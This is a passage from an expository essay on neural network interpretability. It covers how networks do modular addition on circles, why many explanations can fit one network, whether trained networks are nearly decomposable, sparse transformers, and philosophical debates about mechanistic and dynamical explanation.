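The score is 1 for c = 1, 0.87 for its neighbours 0 and 2, and −1 for 7, on the opposite side. The right answer is only slightly ahead, but adding the scores from a second circle, with steps of 150°, widens the gap. On that circle, the right answer also scores 1 but its neighbours score −0.87. The total is 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113.

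They found the method in the weights as well as in the behaviour. The weights from the last block of units to the scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five circles. Along each of the ten corresponding directions, the cosine or sine of the combined angle accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the units' activity. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, whereas removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines reduced its error on new pairs.

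### A second method, or the same one?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with modulus 59. A standard transformer used the method above, which they call the Clock. This method requires multiplying quantities from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. When the researchers held the attention weights constant, the network still placed the numbers on circles but used another method, the Pizza.

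The Pizza averages the two points. With modulus 12, the average of the points for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°, half the angle of the answer. For 6 and 7, the average lies at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, since 390° is a full turn more. The network therefore needs to double the angle, for which absolute values are enough, and ordinary units can compute those easily. However, the average lies closer to the centre the further apart the two numbers are, so its score is weaker:

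score(c) = |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c)).

| Sum | Right answer | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The points for 9 and 3 are opposite each other on the circle, so their average is the centre. The average of 10 and 4 is also the centre, although the answer to that sum is 2, so the Pizza can't distinguish the two sums. With modulus 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one circle left, and 91.4 per cent with three. The mistakes occurred at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza's formula predicts. That formula also accounted for over 99 per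 cent of the variance in the scores from each single circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock's formula.

Small changes in a network's width or attention strength can switch it abruptly from one method to the other. Some networks run several imperfect versions side by side, and others don't use circles at all. Knowing the task and roughly how engineers built the network is therefore not enough to tell which algorithm it learned.

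Zhong and colleagues tried every input to establish that a layer doubles the angle, but did not explain how its units do so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains this by analysing the layer as computing an integral numerically. Other work plays down the difference between the two methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from several remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In both kinds of network, each group of units responds to roughly evenly spaced numbers, such as about every fourth one, and the groups together identify the answer. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly proposes that both methods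 compute the same map from two angles to one, but through different intermediate steps.

These descriptions can all be correct, just as gate and transistor diagrams can both correctly describe an adder. But the more general ones don't predict that a Pizza network reduced to one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers while a Clock network won't, so explaining such failures requires the finer distinction.

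Trigonometric addition also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds it in an image-generating network that does modular addition with pictures. But a model trained on ordinary text may solve cyclic problems differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

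### Many algorithms for one network

The Clock and the Pizza are methods that different networks use. A more serious problem is that several incompatible explanations can pass the tests for a single network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "x or y, but not both" or as "x without y, or y without x", which have different intermediate steps.

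Méloux and colleagues first ran every circuit without the rest of the network and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every way of interpreting its units as logic gates that was consistent with the units' activations. This gave 45,543 interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They then started from algorithms instead, and tested two of the 56 candidates. Both fitted the network in more than one place, with a total of 159 alignments that had an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

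Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

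The XOR task probably exaggerates the problem. Apart from some added noise, it has only four inputs, so an explanation has to pass very few distinct tests. The adder of three digits has a thousand inputs, and the table above shows how a second source can rule out explanations that the first can't. Running a circuit on its own also doesn't show that the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, but say somebody would have to show why the problem disappears in them. They are right that a perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is the only one.

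### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. Distributed alignment search rotates the activations, which is a linear operation, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear translations. Without any limit on these, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

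- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The adding network shows why this is possible. If every input produces different activations in a layer, a complicated enough translation can recover x, y and z from them and compute whatever variables the algorithm has. After an interchange intervention, it can map the new values of those variables to activations that make the rest of the network output 12. The network then passes the test because of the computation done by the translation.

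Sutter and colleagues then showed that such translations can be learned. They used a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With linear translations, the obvious algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the results, fitted well in the first two layers but much worse in the third. With nonlinear translations, it fitted almost perfectly in all three layers, and the fit exceeded 80 per cent even in an untrained network with random weights.

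They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one in which John hands a book to Mary. The algorithm's only intermediate variable was the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, yet with nonlinear translations the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex translation scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to solve the task only around step 3,000. An algorithm can therefore match a network perfectly even when the network can't do the task.

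### The rock and the network

This result resembles Putnam and Searle's argument that, with suitable labels, even a rock performs almost any computation. David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the system must be organised so that it would go through the right steps from other states and with other inputs, as well as in its actual history. For computations with several variables, he also required a separate physical part for each variable.

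Interchange interventions test the first of these conditions by putting the network into states it would not otherwise have been in. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that this test isn't enough if the translation is unrestricted. The second condition would give the translation much less freedom, because each variable must have its own group of neurons, with no mixing beforehand. But researchers had good reason to give up this condition. Trained networks often spread a variable over neurons that also do other things, so the question is how much mixing to allow.

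**Linear translations.** Allowing only rotations rules out most of the absurd matches. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear translations fitted well only towards the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. There is some reason to prefer them, since each unit begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use whatever a rotation isolates. A rotation can also isolate the circles in modular addition, because each circle lies in a plane. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, which this restriction would miss. Linear translations were also sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even a rotation may supply part of the solution. Méloux and colleagues, citing work by Makelov and others, add that a swap may activate a normally dormant pathway.

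**New inputs.** A translation that has only memorised its training examples should fail on different ones. When Sutter and colleagues tested the Pythia translations on names that had not appeared in training, the translations had low accuracy. This check is useful, but the new inputs have to differ enough from the training inputs. In the task with pairs of objects, the nonlinear translations also worked on unseen test inputs, which came from the same source as the training inputs. The check also doesn't help with the XOR network, because its explanations already cover every possible combination of inputs.

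**Simplicity.** One could prefer the smallest circuit or the simplest translation. Méloux and colleagues found that this preference didn't single out one explanation, and doubted that anyone should reject a completely different account because it has one more unit. With translations, researchers have to trade simplicity against accuracy, and nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler translation. Researchers had earlier debated how complex a probe may be, without reaching agreement. A more modest precaution is to fit the same kind of translation to an untrained copy of the network. If it scores just as well there, the score isn't evidence of what the network has learned.

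These objections apply less to the explanations of modular addition, which don't depend on a flexible translation. Nanda and colleagues could read the cosines and sines directly from the weights, and Zhong and colleagues' formula predicted which sums the network would get wrong when only one circle was left.

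## Are trained neural networks nearly decomposable?

The networks that add on a circle each do only one small task. A network that does many tasks would be easier to explain if the parts that handled them affected one another only weakly or through only a few quantities. Engineers design computers this way, and Simon thought evolution would produce such systems too, but it isn't obvious that gradient descent would.

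### Evolution and gradient descent

Simon's argument about the watchmakers doesn't apply to gradient descent, which adjusts a complete network from the start. No part has to be stable on its own before the others exist. Training also loses almost no progress when it is interrupted, because engineers save the weights and resume from them.

Simon's safe with the clicking dials is a closer comparison, since opening it involves a search. Gradient descent gets something like a click from every weight, even when the weights aren't independent, because it calculates how a small change in each would affect the loss while the others stay as they are. The trouble comes when it changes them all together. Suppose that changing either of two weights by δ alters the loss by −δ, and that changing both alters it by

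−2δ + 5δ²,

where the last term comes from their interaction. Changing both by 0.5 raises the loss by 0.25, although either change alone would have lowered it. If the change is only 0.01, the interaction cancels just 2.5 per cent of the improvement. Strong interactions therefore spoil large random mutations more than they spoil the small steps of gradient descent. They can still slow training by forcing engineers to keep the steps small, so gradient descent may favour independent parts a little. But this is a much weaker pressure than the one Simon described.

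Even simulated evolution doesn't reliably produce modular systems, that is, systems whose units fall into groups with few or weak links between them. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved circuits of logic gates. One goal was to output 1 if two conditions held: exactly one of the inputs X and Y was 1, and exactly one of Z and W was 1. When this goal stayed fixed, the circuits solved the problem but were usually not modular. When the goal kept switching between requiring both conditions and requiring at least one, the circuits evolved separate parts for checking each condition. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks to recognise patterns on the left and right of an artificial retina. Selecting for performance alone rarely produced modular networks, but selecting for both performance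 and fewer connections did.

Language models train under different conditions. Their training text contains many tasks with shared subproblems, but the loss averages over a mixture of text, so the goal doesn't switch back and forth. Engineers often penalise the squares of the weights rather than the number of connections. If one connection with a weight of 1 carries a signal, the penalty is 1. If two units hold the same signal and each passes on half of it through a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Penalising squared weights therefore favours spreading a signal over more connections, whereas penalising the number of connections would favour using one.

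### Dividing the graph of weights

One way to look for Simon's property is to treat a network as a graph, in which units are points and the absolute values of the weights are the strengths of the links. Daniel Filan and colleagues did this in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). They divided the units into groups and calculated the n-cut, which adds up, over all groups,

weight of the links leaving the group / total weight of the links of the group's units,

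counting a link inside a group once for each end. For Simon's building with two rooms, where heat flows at rate 1 within a room and 0.01 through the wall, each room contributes 0.02/2.02, so the n-cut is about 0.02. For the ring of four cubicles, where every rate is 1, it is 1.

The researchers pruned each network by removing many of its smallest weights, then compared it with 320 copies in which they had shuffled the weights of every layer. Every network trained on pictures of clothing had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies. So did two-thirds of those trained on handwritten digits, but only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Five of those ten had a higher n-cut than all their copies. A sequel, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), used 12 groups instead of 4 and also covered convolutional networks.

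A network that beats its shuffled copies has more grouping than chance would produce, but it may still not be nearly decomposable. The weights may also misrepresent which parts interact. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, a series by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, discusses "interference weights", which can be large even between components that never interact on real data. They arise because a transformer's components share a residual stream of limited width.

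In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether networks with more modular weights compute more simply. Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights of a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Pruning made the weights more modular, raising the gap between the n-cut of shuffled copies and that of the network from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70 per cent and 1.03 at 90 per cent. For each of 100 classes, Zhang then searched for a small set of activations, or circuit, that reproduced the network's decisions about that class about equally well in every model. The circuits contained on average 15 per cent of the 74,160 activations in the original network. They were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger in the pruned networks, and circuits for different classes overlapped at least as much. Modular weights are therefore weak evidence that a network's functions are separate.

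### Removing one function and sparing another

A network might also keep its functions apart without having separate groups of units for them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for separate sets of directions in the activations. They multiply a layer's activations h by a table of numbers Q and divide the result into three blocks:

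Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest).

The first block should hold what function A needs, the second what function B needs, and the third everything else. They define three levels of modularity by what Q may do:

- **Unit-level:** Q only reorders the units, so each function must have units of its own.
- **Orthogonal:** Q may rotate the activations.
- **Linear:** Q may also stretch and skew them, within limits and as long as the change is reversible.

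To test a division, they set one block to zero at every step while the network runs, convert the activations back and measure the accuracy on both tasks. Their index of the strength of a double dissociation is

index = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop,

or 0 if this is negative. In one experiment, ten small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and feed their activations back into themselves, received evidence about motion and colour at the same time. A signal told them which to report. With a linear division, the average accuracies were:

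| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This is relatively high, because guessing gives 50 per cent and the index can hardly exceed 0.37 here. Reordering or rotating the activations gave an index near zero.

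The main experiment trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks, and Saha and colleagues present results for two that have little in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. The results depended on the function f that each unit applies to its summed input. With softplus, which is never negative and grows without limit, the index was 0.59 for single units, 0.73 after a rotation and 0.70 after a general linear map. With tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, the index was 0.00 when they assigned units by how much each unit's activity varied in each task, and 0.08 for the best reassignment they found. A rotation raised it to 0.37 and a linear map to 0.47. Someone who looked only at single units would have concluded that the tanh networks mix the two tasks completely.

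A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network doesn't have, as nonlinear translations did in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. Saha and colleagues checked for this on the motion and colour networks. The real maps had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretch the activations by the same amounts and 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. They report no controls on untrained networks. A fully untrained network has no accuracy to lose, but one with random internal connections and a trained output layer would have been a useful comparison.

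Two other pairs among the 11 tasks shared some computation, for example because one task was the same comparison as the other with a delay added. For these pairs, the index never rose above 0.052, even with the most favourable linear map. Low values are expected if the network uses the same parts for both tasks, but the strong result in the main experiment therefore comes from a single pair, chosen because its tasks had nothing in common.

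That experiment is also a weak test of near-decomposability. An input specifies the task on each trial, so the directions for one task may simply be inactive during the other, whereas Simon's property concerns how strongly parts interact while both are active. The motion and colour experiment is more informative because both kinds of evidence arrive together. The network can largely lose the ability to use one kind and still use the other. But removing everything outside the two blocks lowered both accuracies by about 15 points, so the two functions also depend on something they share. The index doesn't measure how many quantities pass between the blocks and the rest of the network, so it provides little evidence about whether the interfaces are narrow.

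For larger vision and language models, Saha and colleagues use retrieval instead of ablation. They look for one block in which a picture's nearest neighbours show the same scene, and another in which they share its artistic style. In the vision transformer Swin-Base, a picture's nearest neighbours in the style block matched its style 16 times as often as those in the content block, compared with 1.1 times when the researchers only reordered the units. They found a similar separation between syntax and meaning in language models. These results show that the information is separable, but not that the network uses it separately. This distinction matters because, in the motion and colour networks, single directions predicted the strength of the motion and colour evidence well, yet removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

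### One component per class

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask whether a classifier can be replaced by smaller components, one for each class. Each component is a copy of the network with some units removed. It gives a score for its class, and the class with the highest score wins. They test the combined components on the 20 per cent of inputs for which the original network's two highest scores are closest, since these are the decisions a change is most likely to reverse. A decomposition passes if it meets three conditions:

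- The components and the original disagree on at most 10 per cent of these inputs, after an allowance for sampling error.
- For any two components, the units they share make up at most half of the units that either one uses.
- Every component leaves out at least 30 per cent of the units.

| Network and task | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 14 encyclopedia topics | 5.2% (6.4% with allowance) | 0.36 | Pass |
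| BERT, 4 news topics | 21.3% (24.7% with allowance) | 0.40 | Fail |
| ResNet-34, 10 kinds of photograph | Above the limit | Within the limit | Fail |
| DeiT-small, 10 kinds of photograph | Above the limit | Within the limit | Fail |

BERT is a transformer for text, ResNet-34 is a convolutional network and DeiT-small is a vision transformer. For the two vision networks, Lee and colleagues could reduce the disagreement by removing single weights instead of whole units, but the components then overlapped almost completely. They conclude that language transformers are decomposable and vision networks are not. Four cases are too few to support this, since BERT passed on only one of its two tasks.

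The second condition is also easy to meet. Two random halves of a network share a quarter of its units and together cover three-quarters, so their overlap is about 0.33. The components that passed each contained half the units, and their largest overlap was 0.36, so they are hardly more distinct than random halves. Their low disagreement with the full network is still an achievement, because other methods that pruned whole units from the same network disagreed with it on more than a third of the inputs.

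Lee and colleagues run each component separately from the input onwards and take a single score from each, which gives the components a very narrow interface. In the original network, the units for different classes work side by side and may affect one another at every layer. The test therefore shows that half the units are enough to recognise a class, but it doesn't show that the original network has weakly linked parts.

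### Training networks to have few connections

Researchers can train a network to be easier to take apart, instead of looking for separate parts in an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For every task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held all other nodes at their average values. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from a dense model (one trained without the limit on nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well.

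One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one unit detects any opening quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. This kind of narrow interface makes the four-bit adder easy to analyse.

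Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two nested ones. It averages the output of an open-bracket detector over all the tokens so far and closes two lists if the average is high. The average is 0.1 for one bracket in 10 tokens but only 0.05 for two brackets in 40, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short unnested one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

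Sparse weights limit how many other parts each part can affect directly, but they don't guarantee near-decomposability, because a network can have few connections without its parts forming groups, as in the ring of cubicles. Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls weight sparsity a straightforward way to exclude interference weights, at a "terrible cost". Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

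Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. But the search could also find circuits that the model doesn't use. Drori made up a nonsense task where the right next word is "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got over 95 per cent of these right, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the examples used for the search, the two names always differed in gender, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many searches found a circuit that failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81 per cent of such cases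 right. Drori concludes that the problem lies in the search method, not in sparse training. But if the search can find such circuits, a small circuit is weaker evidence of separate parts than it seems.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test single weights instead of searching for circuits. They remove a weight, find where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this recovers at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect, while restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25 per cent. On new text, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models passed reliably, as did 9.6 per cent in one of Drori's models. In two dense models, 1.5 and 0.4 per cent did.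 Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description.

A related approach limits how many units are active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a language model with 8,192 units in each of its five blocks, but only the 8 most active contribute at any token. Another language model wrote descriptions of the units and used them to predict when each would be active. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the units of a dense model that had an eighth as many and predicted text equally well. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 units reproduced at least 95 per cent of the probability the model gave to its prediction, and the median circuit had 12. Having few active units reduces the number of interactions to follow on any one input, but each unit can still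 interact with many others across inputs.

### From sparse models back to dense ones

A sparse model that does a task with a few connections shows that such a solution exists, but a dense model may do the task differently. When Korznikov and colleagues trained dense blocks to imitate their sparse ones, each dense unit mixed the roles of about 150 sparse units. Pruning a trained network doesn't necessarily undo such mixing, as Zhang found with the vision transformer. Zhang also cites work by Yan and colleagues, who rewrote a trained network's weights as products of sparse matrices and found smaller circuits that were just as accurate.

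To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing four-layer dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble the one for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a smaller effect. These results show that the two models' signals correspond to some extent, but training encouraged the sparse model to match the dense one. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

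Dense models may also have smaller circuits than researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary neurons of language models work as well as sparse autoencoders for finding circuits with few parts. But a small circuit for one behaviour does not show how strongly its parts interact with the rest of the network during other behaviours. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may carry out complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

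## Explanations that do not take the system apart

If a large network has no small, nearly independent parts, there may still be other ways to explain it. Philosophers of neuroscience debated this question about brains before it came up for language models. In 2011 Kaplan and Craver, and Kaplan and Bechtel, claimed that every explanation of a biological system must ultimately rest on a mechanism. In *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2012) replied that decomposition and localisation define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in systems neuroscience use neither, unless the two terms are defined so loosely that they mean nothing. They concluded that mechanists must either stretch their account to cover these cases or admit that not all explanation in biology is mechanistic.

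Burnston's cases in *Getting over Atomism* include explanations of cognitive capacities and of disorders such as schizophrenia and autism, in which brain regions interact over long distances in ways that depend on timing and context. A follow-up, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, turns the argument into a dilemma for mechanists. Their philosophy is often false if it requires decomposition and localisation, and too broad to differ from causal explanation in general if it doesn't. The minimal definition of a mechanism does risk being this broad.

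### Movement through a state space

A dynamical explanation describes how the state of the whole system changes. The state is the list of current values of all the system's variables, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per variable. As the system runs, the point follows a path called a trajectory. A fixed point is a state that the system never leaves unless something disturbs it. A fixed point is an attractor if all trajectories that start near it lead to it.

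Models of memory use attractors. In *Dynamical stability for dense patterns in attractor neural networks* (2025), a network stores a pattern of activity as an attractor, so it settles into the stored pattern even when it starts from a noisy or incomplete version. The smallest example needs two units, with activations a and b. At every step, each unit adds up both activations and applies the function tanh:

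next a = next b = tanh(a + b).

If the units start at 0.3 and −0.1, both go to 0.20, then 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settle at 0.96. If they start at −0.3 and 0.1, they settle at −0.96. The network stores one bit, the sign of a + b. Zero is also a fixed point, but a small deviation shared by both units doubles at each step near zero, whereas near 0.96 it shrinks to about a sixth of its size.

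This picture shows which disturbances erase the memory. When both units are at 0.96, lowering one of them by 1 leaves a sum of 0.92, and the network recovers. Lowering both by 1 makes the sum −0.08, and the bit flips.

Neither unit stores the bit alone, because if either is held at zero, the other's activity slowly fades. But a mechanist can fairly say that the example still has parts, since the attractors are created by two units that excite themselves and each other. The dynamical description becomes more useful when there are hundreds of units, because it explains why the network recovers from noise without requiring us to track each one. We still have to examine the units and their connections to find out how the connections create the attractors, or what happens when a particular connection breaks.

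### The pattern of connections

A topological explanation derives a system's behaviour from its pattern of connections, regardless of what is connected. Under the definition Kostic and Khalifa give in *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms*, a topological property explains an empirical one if the empirical property would have been different had the topological one been different.

Suppose 100 people stand in a ring, and each knows the two nearest people on each side. Half of the pairs among any person's acquaintances know each other, and this proportion is called the clustering coefficient. If everyone who hears a piece of news tells all their acquaintances at the next step, the news takes 25 steps to reach the far side. If one person also knows the person directly opposite, news from either of them reaches everyone in 13 steps, while the average clustering hardly changes. Networks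 that combine high clustering with short paths are called small-world networks. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* is a small-world network, and this explains why information travels through it more efficiently than through a regular or random network.

Kostic and Khalifa grant that the worm example is also mechanistic, because its nodes are neurons and its links are the connections between them. Their counterexample is a study of the macaque cortex by Adachi and colleagues. Activity in two brain areas often rises and falls together even when the areas are connected only through a third. To find out why such pairs contribute as much as they do to the correlations among 39 areas, Adachi and colleagues simulated thousands of random networks. Networks with as many connected triplets of areas as the macaque cortex accounted for the contribution much better than networks that matched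 it in clustering or other respects.

Kostic and Khalifa argue that this explanation is not mechanistic, because the count includes triplets with no causal link to the pairs in question, and because a property of the whole network explains something about its parts instead of the other way round. The first reason is weaker than it looks, since few triplets in a densely connected cortex are likely to be causally unconnected to the rest. Still, the count explains why networks with quite different links can show similar correlations, which a list of areas and their functions would not. It doesn't explain how signals synchronize two areas.

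Topology explains less about a trained neural network. Engineers set the connections before training, so a transformer has the same pattern of connections when its weights are random as when it can write code. The pattern can explain how quickly information can travel between two places, but not what the network has learned. Considering the strengths of the connections as well helps only to a limited extent. Zhang's pruned vision transformers, for example, had more modular weights but not simpler circuits.

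### Parts whose jobs change

Critics who infer from strong interactions that decomposition must fail assume that it requires what Burnston calls atomism. Under atomism, each part's function can be stated with little reference to the rest of the system, and these functions together explain the whole. Burnston agrees that brains violate atomism. Neuroscientists long described the visual area MT as processing motion, but 94 per cent of its cells also respond to depth, so researchers cannot divide it into a motion part and a depth part. He thinks decomposition requires less than atomism. Researchers must be able to say what each part does in a given context, and the parts must differ in how their functions vary between contexts.

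His main case is multiplexing, in which the same cells carry different signals, much as radio stations share the air by using different frequencies. The electrical activity around a group of neurons rises and falls rhythmically, and a neuron's firing can depend on the rhythm's frequency or on the stage of its cycle. For example, some cells might fire equally often for light and dark stimuli, but at the peaks of the rhythm for dark and at the troughs for light. Other regions can then distinguish the two stimuli by this timing.

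Canolty and colleagues recorded the same cells in monkeys' motor cortex while the monkeys reached for a target and while they moved a computer cursor using an electrode implanted over those cells. In both tasks the cells' firing depended on a background rhythm of 12 to 30 cycles per second, but in a different, repeatable way in each. The cells therefore have two functions, and the rhythm helps to explain how they switch between them.

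Topological measures can even help to find components. Several of the brain's memory regions synchronised at 1 to 4 cycles per second when people recalled which shops in a virtual town were close together, and at 7 to 10 when they recalled the order in which they had visited the shops. The medial temporal lobe had the most links to other regions in both tasks, so the researchers proposed that it coordinates the rhythm. Burnston admits that most of this evidence is correlational, but when experimenters disrupted the synchrony between two such regions in rats, the rats became worse at forming memories.

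Burnston's reply succeeds against the claim that a part needs one fixed function. It works best when there are few contexts and researchers can recognise them in advance. If every input were its own context, describing what a part does in each would mean recording everything it does. GPT-2's backup heads are a manageable case because what they do seems to depend largely on earlier heads, but a neuron that responds to dozens of unrelated things is harder to describe this way.

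### Mathematical descriptions of mechanisms

Zednik's *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation* offers another defense of mechanistic explanation, arguing that mathematics and simulation let people describe mechanisms that are not easily divided into parts. One example is a simulated agent that Randall Beer produced with an evolutionary algorithm. It has 14 artificial neurons and moves left and right beneath a falling object. The algorithm selected agents that caught circles and avoided diamonds, and the successful ones unexpectedly swept from side to side before settling on a position.

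Sixteen equations describe the agent and its environment completely, but reading them doesn't show why the agent sweeps. The neurons interact densely with one another and with the environment through the agent's movements, so Zednik classes the system as non-decomposable in Herbert Simon's sense. Beer nevertheless divided it into two parts, the agent (including its brain) and the environment. For every relative position of agent and object, he calculated the velocity the agent would eventually reach if its view stayed the same. He then drew the agent's actual path over a map of these velocities. The agent reverses when it spends long enough in a region where the eventual velocity points the other way, and overshoots when it passes through too quickly. Changing the size or shape of a region led to right and wrong choices that the map predicted.

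This is a modest mechanistic explanation. Dividing the system into agent and environment works because the interface between them is narrow. The agent affects the environment only by moving sideways, and the environment affects the agent only through its sensors. The map explains the sweeping, but not how the 14 neurons produce the velocities.

In another of Zednik's examples, Izquierdo and Lockery evolved circuits to steer a simulated worm towards a chemical. The 77 successful circuits had different connections, but they all turned the worm towards the source when the concentration rose and away when it fell. Someone who studied only one circuit's weights would not have known which details mattered.

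Bechtel argues that dynamical explanation is compatible with decomposing a system into parts. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder presented Watt's governor as a dynamical system without components that each perform an operation. Bechtel replies that the spindle arms and the valve plainly do different jobs. Similarly, researchers have identified 32 visual regions in the macaque brain, with about a third of all possible connections between them. They still assign colour, shape and movement to different regions. In integrated mechanisms like these, the dynamical model shows how the parts behave together.

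### Fixed points in trained networks

Recurrent neural networks suit this combined approach because they apply the same function F at every step. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes a method that David Sussillo and Omri Barak introduced. For a given input x, researchers search for states h that minimise

q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖².

Where q is zero, the network's state does not change, so h is a fixed point. Researchers then approximate F near h with a linear function, which shows the directions in which small disturbances grow or shrink, as in the two-unit memory.

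*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that in networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative, the state typically moves along a line of stable fixed points. The line can act as a running total because the state stays where the last informative word left it. With N categories, the attractors form a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) describes a network modelled on the prefrontal cortex that judged either the colour or the motion of a stimulus. The network accumulated evidence along a continuous attractor, and the context changed the direction in which its state moved.

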